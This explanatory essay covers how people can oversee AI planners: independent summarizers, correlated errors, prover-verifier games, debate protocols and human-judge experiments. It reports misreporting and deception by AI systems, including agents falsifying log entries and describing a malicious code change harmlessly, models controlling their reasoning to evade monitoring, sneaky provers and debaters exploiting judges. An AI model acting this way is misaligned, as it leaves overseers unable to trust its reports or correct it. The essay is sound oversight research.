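Models may also get better at controlling what they write. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning, and considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A reviewer therefore has good reason to investigate a problem that the planner's reasoning mentions, such as neighbouring wells failing, but can take little reassurance from reasoning that mentions no problems.

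### Making the planner's text easier to check

Developers could train the planner to write text that a weaker reader can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a small verifier, which stood in for a person who knows less than the system they are checking, to predict whether a solution was correct. They also trained a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover to write incorrect ones that fooled it. They then trained the verifier again on the new solutions and repeated the process.

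The results carried over to people with limited time, who became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions as training progressed but less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's. The method makes honest text easier to check, but it also produces a model that is better at misleading people. A reviewer who receives an unusually clear summary needs to know whether the model that wrote it was trained to be helpful or sneaky.

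Training a model to be both correct and easy to check can make it less accurate, a loss that researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by splitting the work between two models. The first solves the problem and receives no further training, so its accuracy can't fall. The second, the translator, learns to rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier can check. The rewritten solutions seemed easier to check, but nobody has yet measured how much they help people.

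A translator for plans would fall between the planner and an independent summarizer. It would see the planner's full solution and could specialize in explaining it, but its training would still reward it for getting a verifier to accept the text. To tell a helpful translation from a sneaky one, developers would also need plans whose effects they already knew.

### Reconstructing a very long record

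The non-profit METR, which tests AI systems, has had to act as an independent summarizer. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during an incident that OpenAI later asked outsiders to examine. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) describes how two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened.

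Besides the messages, they had about 1,300 logs of individual agents, many of them millions of tokens long. They couldn't read all this themselves, so they used agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it, with about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and didn't always highlight the most important findings.

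To check how complete their records were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the logs for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board. Because many logs had gaps, the collection contained only a little over 90% of that activity. Someone reviewing an irrigation plan could likewise trace 100 randomly chosen figures to saved calculations, but this wouldn't reveal a forecast missing from the plan.

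At least 96 logs also contained entries the agents had falsified. All the cases METR found were small and obvious, but METR couldn't rule out subtler ones. An independent summarizer needs a log that the planner can't edit, or it may faithfully summarize a false record.

The AI analysts made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data when it drew an early chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The investigators took some time to notice such errors. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had written a harmless-sounding description of a malicious change to a program. The first analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second suggested that the first might have made it sound too worrying.

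About 5% of the agents under investigation also ran on Sol. METR found no specific case in which its analysts lied, but isn't confident it would have noticed if they had. It thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but nobody could have read so much in six days.

The investigation answered a limited set of questions that METR and OpenAI had agreed on. A full investigation, one that also covered the causes in training, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators could read the agents' written reasoning and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers, which an independent summarizer might not be able to do. They couldn't question the model behind most of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

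### Different models, same mistakes

A second model is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that two models often gave the same answer when both were wrong. A model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though neither company had announced any connection. More accurate models had more correlated errors, so the problem may get worse as planners and summarizers improve.

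*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how this limits voting. When several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, 87% of them on average picked the same wrong option. A majority vote of fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper presents as a sign that the models collectively know the answer. But if each question had four options, at least one of fifteen random guesses would be right about 98.7% of the time.

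Suppose three summarizers each miss 20% of serious harms, and half of each one's misses come from a shared blind spot, such as water that flows across district boundaries. Together they would miss slightly more than 10% of harms, compared with 0.8% (0.2³) if their errors were independent. Adding 97 more summarizers with the same blind spot would still leave about 10% undetected.

If another model chooses the best summary, it may favour its own. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank answers to medical questions, including their own. To separate favouritism from real differences in quality, the study compared how each model ranked its own answer with how other models ranked it. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the others did. Hiding who had written the answers didn't remove the bias, which was slightly smaller when the models knew.

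*Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that models also favour other models that are from the same family or behave similarly. Similar models can also be more easily misled by each other's errors, because a model gives more weight to another system's wrong answer when it was already likely to make the same mistake, according to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026). It therefore seems safer for an independent summarizer to write its account before seeing the planner's, and for neither of them to judge which account is better.

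### Choosing an arrangement

A reviewer could rely on the planner alone, on one independent summarizer, on both with their disagreements shown, or on several independent summarizers from different developers. Here is how each arrangement would probably handle five kinds of failure:

| Failure | Planner only | Independent only | Both | Several developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner claims work that its log shows it didn't do | Misses it | Usually catches it | Usually catches it | Usually catches it |
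| The planner omits a harm that is in its records | Misses it | Catches it if the summarizer understands the records | Catches it if the summarizer understands the records | Better chance of catching it |
| The planner foresees a harm but doesn't record it | Catches it only if the planner reports it | Misses it unless the summarizer works it out | Catches it if either reports it | Misses it unless a summarizer works it out |
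| A summarizer misreads the plan | Doesn't arise | Misses it | Often shows a disagreement | Often shows a disagreement |
| All the models share a misconception | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

For most important plans, showing the reviewer both the planner's summary and an independent one seems better than choosing between them. The planner might report that the irrigation scheme has no effect outside the valley, while the independent summarizer reports that six wells are close to the valley's boundary and that it can't find a forecast for the other side. The reviewer wouldn't yet know whether people there would lose water, but would know to ask for that forecast. If neither summary mentioned the boundary, their agreement would be weak evidence of safety, because the planner and the summarizer might both have overlooked it.

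Independent checking works best with specific instructions. Yang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra compare 419 reports with the agents' logs, looking for the kinds of false claim they had already identified. It scored 93 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed problems and false alarms. When they asked it only to find unfaithful claims, it scored about 13 points lower. The logs contained most of the information the checker needed, but a checker may not have that much information about a plan whose effects lie in the future. The checker's ability also matters. In METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), a model's accuracy at catching another model doing a hidden extra task depended on the relative strength of the two.

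Using summarizers from several developers reduces the risk that one company's training has shaped every summary. The reviewer should look at any serious harm that even one of them reports, since a majority vote could discard the only correct warning. This will also produce more false alarms. If each of five summarizers wrongly reports a serious harm in 10% of harmless plans, and their errors are independent, about 41% of harmless plans will reach the reviewer with at least one false alarm. Requiring each warning to cite the relevant calculation or log entry would make false alarms quicker to dismiss. It would also make summarizers less likely to report that a necessary calculation is missing, so the reviewer should accept a missing calculation as grounds for a warning.

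Once two or three language models have checked the summary, a different kind of check may help more than another model. A hydrologist who pumps a test well for a month and measures the water level across the boundary could still be wrong about the aquifer, but probably not for the same reasons as five models trained on much of the same text.

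## Does questioning the system reveal more than reading a summary?

A reviewer who reads a fixed summary learns only what its writer included. In interactive review, the reviewer or another AI acting for them can also question the planner and challenge its answers. Theoretical computer science gives strong reasons to expect this to help, but the gains in experiments with people have been modest.

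### What a follow-up question can prove

Suppose the irrigation planner claims it can tell the water of two aquifers apart, as evidence that they aren't connected. The reviewer can't taste any difference, and a written statement that the samples differ would prove nothing. But the reviewer can toss a coin in private, hand over a sample from the north or the south aquifer depending on the result, and ask which it is. A planner that was bluffing would be right half the time. Its chance of being right 20 times in a row is

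*(1/2)²⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,000,000*

The test works only because the planner can't predict the questions. If the reviewer published the order of the samples beforehand, the planner could recite it.

Computer scientists call such an exchange an interactive proof, and they have worked out how much more a checker can verify with one than with a fixed proof. A checker with limited time who reads a fixed proof can verify claims in the class NP, meaning claims with a proof that is quick to check, even if it is very hard to find. An example is the claim that some pumping timetable meets every farm's needs, since anyone who has the timetable can quickly check it.

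In 1990, Adi Shamir completed the proof that a checker who can ask a powerful prover random follow-up questions can verify claims in the class PSPACE, with only a tiny chance of error. This class covers every problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if it would need billions of years. One example is deciding whether a player can force a win in a game with a limited number of moves. A fixed proof of this might have to list an answer to every possible reply. Nearly all computer scientists believe that PSPACE is larger than NP, the class of claims that can be verified by reading a short, fixed proof, but nobody has proved it.

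This theorem holds however dishonest the prover is, which is encouraging for plan review. But it covers only claims with an exact meaning, so it doesn't apply to a claim like "the region will be better off."

### Two systems in front of a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a version for ordinary language, in which an opponent asks the hard questions. Two AI systems each state an answer and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and the game is zero-sum.

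"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two systems advise a traveller on where to go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller might never have thought about passports, but can judge the point once one of the systems raises it.

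If *H* is the judge's verdict on a question *q*, a debate with one statement from each side tests whether

*there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = yes*

One debater can say something that convinces the judge whatever the other replies. Irving and colleagues showed that with enough rounds and perfect play, such debates can settle any question in PSPACE, while a judge who hears a single unopposed answer can settle only questions in NP.

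Debate also differs from the chess engine's best line, which answered only one of 810,000 possible sequences of replies. A debate follows only one line too, but an opponent trying to refute the claim chooses the replies. If a strong opponent can't refute it, that is some evidence that the claim also holds in the lines nobody explored.

Whether questioning a system reveals more than reading its summary depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They tested it only on a very simple task. Two programs with access to an image of a handwritten digit debated which digit it was by revealing single pixels to a third program, the judge, which received only those pixels. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

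### Finding one error among a million

Suppose the irrigation planner divides the aquifer into 1,024 blocks and forecasts how much water each will lose in each of the next 1,024 weeks, or nearly 20 years. The 1,048,576 forecasts add up to a loss of 40 million cubic metres. A critic knows that one forecast is too low by enough to change the decision.

The planner has to split the figures into two halves and state a total for each, and the two totals must add up to 40 million. The critic points to the half that contains the false figure. The planner splits that half in the same way, and so on. Ten halvings leave 1,024 figures, and 20 leave one:

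*1,048,576 / 2²⁰ = 1*

The judge has to check 20 small sums and then compare a single figure with the evidence, such as a pumping test. Reading all the figures at one per second would take twelve days without a break. The planner can't avoid being caught by changing its answers partway through, because its totals would no longer add up.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, proved a more general result. One debater writes down the result of every step in a computation, and the other points to a step that doesn't follow. The judge never has to read more than

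*log₂(number of steps) + 3*

bits, where a bit is a single 0 or 1. For our million steps that is 23 bits. Twenty of them identify the disputed step, and the other three give its result and its two inputs. The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, and judging a claim about hydrology will take a person longer than reading a bit.

Halving works well here because the total is a simple sum. Irving and colleagues say it isn't clear that focusing on one consideration gives the right result when many combine in a more complicated way. The critic also has to know which half to point to.

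### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates between people, mainly about counterintuitive physics questions. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers could counter several. For instance, some debaters used an ambiguous word and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The researchers countered this by letting the opponent question a copy of the debater that didn't know which part of the argument was now in dispute.

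In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe a problem they had not solved, which they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument for a wrong answer without either side knowing where the error is. The debater uses many subclaims, each of which is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong and there are ten independent subclaims, the chance that all ten are true is only 1 in 1,024, so the argument almost certainly contains a falsehood.

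Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number too large to factor with known methods, though a quick test shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X*. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which one would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to recognize this trick, but the physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones.

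The same thing could happen with the aquifer forecast. After studying hundreds of similar aquifers, a critic might be sure that the total is wrong without knowing which figures are false. If 50 of the million figures are false, a judge who checks 1,000 at random has only about a 5% chance of finding one. If the planner is honest, every figure the judge checks is correct, but a dishonest critic can keep insisting that there is an error somewhere, and the two debates look almost the same to the judge.

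Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted when an argument is short enough to search or robust enough to hold despite a few errors. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

One response is to have the debaters write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols of this kind in which the honest side can always win with a realistic amount of computation. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the full argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI system's own computation is short.

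### Making the planner answer the doubts

Prover-estimator debate changes the rules so that the critic no longer has to find the flaw. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), a prover splits its claim into subclaims, as before. An estimator then gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover must choose one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither side can locate an error, the estimator wins, because the prover can't show that any particular doubt is unreasonable.

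This protects the judge from obfuscated arguments, but it makes life harder for an honest prover. Suppose a plan is acceptable only if 99 separate claims are all true, and the estimator gives each a 98% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all of them are true is

*0.98⁹⁹ ≈ 14%*

and a sound plan looks bad. The guarantee that an honest prover can win therefore requires a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of the subclaims change slightly. When a true claim has only fragile arguments, the protocol rejects it. An honest estimator doesn't need this assumption to beat a false argument, and it needs only about as much computation as its opponent. But it is guaranteed to win only on average over many questions, so an individual false claim might get through.

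The theory is still changing. In a July 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in their original main theorem caused by their definition of stability. In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues) introduced a simpler protocol that covers each individual claim. In this protocol, the critic either shows that the prover's argument is too fragile or picks a subclaim to dispute.

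They explain stability with a majority vote among published papers, and the same arithmetic applies to an irrigation scheme. Suppose a government will accept the scheme if most of 99 villages keep their water, and the planner says that 66 will. If the scheme fails this test, at most 49 villages will keep their water, so at least 17 of the 66 claims are false. A reviewer who checked ten of the 66 at random would find a false one about 95% of the time. But if the planner says that only 50 villages will keep their water, a single false claim could change the result, so the reviewer would have to check all 50.

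Safety claims are often fragile, because a single exception makes them false. For example, "No village will lose its water" is false if one of 99 villages does, and checking ten at random would find that village only about 10% of the time. A critic who knew which village it was could name it, so the difficulty arises only when nobody knows. Reviewers who rely on these protocols can expect them to reject some safe plans.

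Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box that only answers questions. Further theoretical progress would require assumptions about how people judge.

### What happened when people were the judges

The early experiments were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues showed people one argument for a right answer and one for a wrong answer about a long text they hadn't read in full. The arguments didn't help them choose the right answer. The same group added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), and people still did about equally well with or without the arguments.

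Michael and colleagues had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, and the judge could ask questions and answer with a probability instead of yes or no. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after talking to a single adviser who might be defending the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues (2024) used a similar setup with language models as debaters. They found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further.

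*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) suggests that more than half of the benefit of debate comes from hearing both sides, and the rest from letting them answer each other. On hard questions, an AI judge was right 56.7% of the time after hearing one adviser, 62.0% after hearing two advisers who argued for opposite answers without responding to each other, and 65.7% after a debate.

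Most of these experiments made the judge weaker by hiding the text. The judge could often have answered without help after reading the whole story, but a reviewer might read every page of a superhuman plan and still not understand it. In a review of earlier work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report that when no text is hidden, debate hasn't consistently beaten asking the judge for an answer directly.

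Two later studies used judges who knew less than the debaters or started with mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people who weren't experts in the topics under debate, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half started with a false belief about their topic, for instance that supersonic airliners had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a related question in three turns each, with at most 100 words a turn. Other participants talked to a single adviser instead, and some judged debates in groups:

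| Arrangement | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote of several judges | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three gains from debate were statistically significant, but the final accuracy was low. The percentages for a single judge are consistent with 38 of 92 people answering correctly before debate and 53 after. Random guessing would produce at least 53 correct answers about 9% of the time. Debate clearly moved people away from their mistakes, but this result doesn't show that a single judge did better than chance afterward.

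People's confidence was somewhat informative about whether they were right. When Carro and colleagues kept only the judgments that people rated at least 85 out of 100 for confidence, 75% were correct, but fewer than 28% of the judgments met that threshold. A government could use such a rule to decide which disputes need a closer look, though a quarter of its most confident verdicts would still be wrong.

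The results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 also became less accurate, though the drop may have been chance. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges with simulated backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people. Whether an AI system can stand in for a human judge seems to depend heavily on the model and the questions.

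A wider gap in ability also makes the judge's task harder. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap, but success fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger. None of these experiments involved debaters far beyond human ability, the case that matters most for superhuman plans.

### Critics that read the summary

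A reviewer can get some of the benefit without a full debate by asking another model to criticize the summary. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write such critiques, which helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed, including ones that other people had planted to mislead them. There were also signs that the models could recognize flaws that their critiques left out.

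A critique is useful because the reviewer has to check only what it points to. If a critic writes "the summary omits the source of the water from wells 14 to 19", the reviewer can look up those six wells. The planner's reply can then expose mistakes in the critique too.

In a paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe how this could work for a large change to a program. An AI critic claims that one function returns the wrong value. The AI programmer traces the function step by step and cites the documentation of a library the function uses. The critic replies that the company runs a different version of that library. A person can settle the dispute in a minute by looking up the version number, without reading the program.

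### "Why not that instead?"

Reviewers can also ask the planner to compare its plan with one they had in mind. Subbarao Kambhampati's research group studied such questions in automated planning, the field that builds programs to choose sequences of actions. Kambhampati (2019), in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, treats an explanation as a correction to the listener's picture of the situation. If *M* is what the person believes about the planner's situation, the explanation is the smallest set of changes *E* for which the plan makes sense to someone who believes

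*M + E*

One of his examples is a robot that searches a damaged building while its commander watches from elsewhere. The commander expects it to take the shortest route, but debris blocks that route, so the robot goes another way. It could send the commander its whole updated map, but "the short corridor is blocked" is enough to explain the detour.

The person can also ask "why not this other type of behavior?" The planner then only has to explain the difference between the two plans, which Kambhampati says reduces the listener's mental effort. For example, an official might ask why the planner didn't put the wells on the west side of the valley. If it replies that the west side would yield 30% less water because only the east side reaches the larger aquifer, the official has a reason to ask who else uses that aquifer.

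This method misses problems that the plans share. If wells on either side would drain the neighbours' water, for example, the answer won't mention it. The official could avoid this by always including "do nothing" among the alternatives. The smallest explanation that makes a plan look sensible may also leave out the reason to reject it, since that reason would make the plan look less sensible.

### Knowing what to ask

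Reviewers can only ask questions they can think of, and Wentworth argues that knowing what to ask is the hard part of expertise. An official who has never heard of an aquifer won't ask who shares it. An AI critic with the planner's skills can, so interactive review seems much more promising when the critic does most of the questioning and the person judges the points it raises. This works only if the critic doesn't share the planner's blind spots.

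The planner may also give convincing wrong answers, and training on human approval can make those more common. A debate gives the opponent a reason to expose them, but training also rewards debaters when they mislead the judge. Carro and colleagues report that in one 2026 experiment, models trained through debate became better at mathematics but also learned to exploit their AI judge. In another experiment, debate training reduced such exploitation compared with ordinary training on an AI system's feedback.

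Even when the judge reaches the correct verdict, the debaters can choose what else the judge learns. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, model a debater that shades its statements to convey something unrelated to the question, but too slightly to lose the debate. It can convey more with more rounds. In the irrigation case, a planner could defend its wells accurately but always choose examples that make the neighbouring district look wasteful. The reviewer might reach the right decision about the wells and then treat the district's next request unfairly.

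Time is another constraint. In a five-level argument where each level is as stable as the planner's claim about 66 villages, each attempt to follow the argument down to a single claim has about a (1/4)⁵ chance, or roughly 1 in 1,000, of reaching a false one. About 3,000 attempts would give a 95% chance of finding an error. That is far fewer than the 99⁵, or roughly 9.5 billion, claims at the bottom, but at three minutes each, the attempts would still take a person 150 hours. Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. The mixed results with AI judges are a reason to test such a model on each new kind of question before relying on it.

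Some disagreements would remain even with unlimited time. Both debaters might agree on every effect of the hospital plan without settling whether shorter waits justify a longer journey for one village. If the judge must still name a winner, whichever debater makes its side sound more appealing will win. Irving and colleagues would let a debater win by showing that a question can't be settled. A debater could use that rule here to argue that only a value judgment remains, which the reviewer would have to make.
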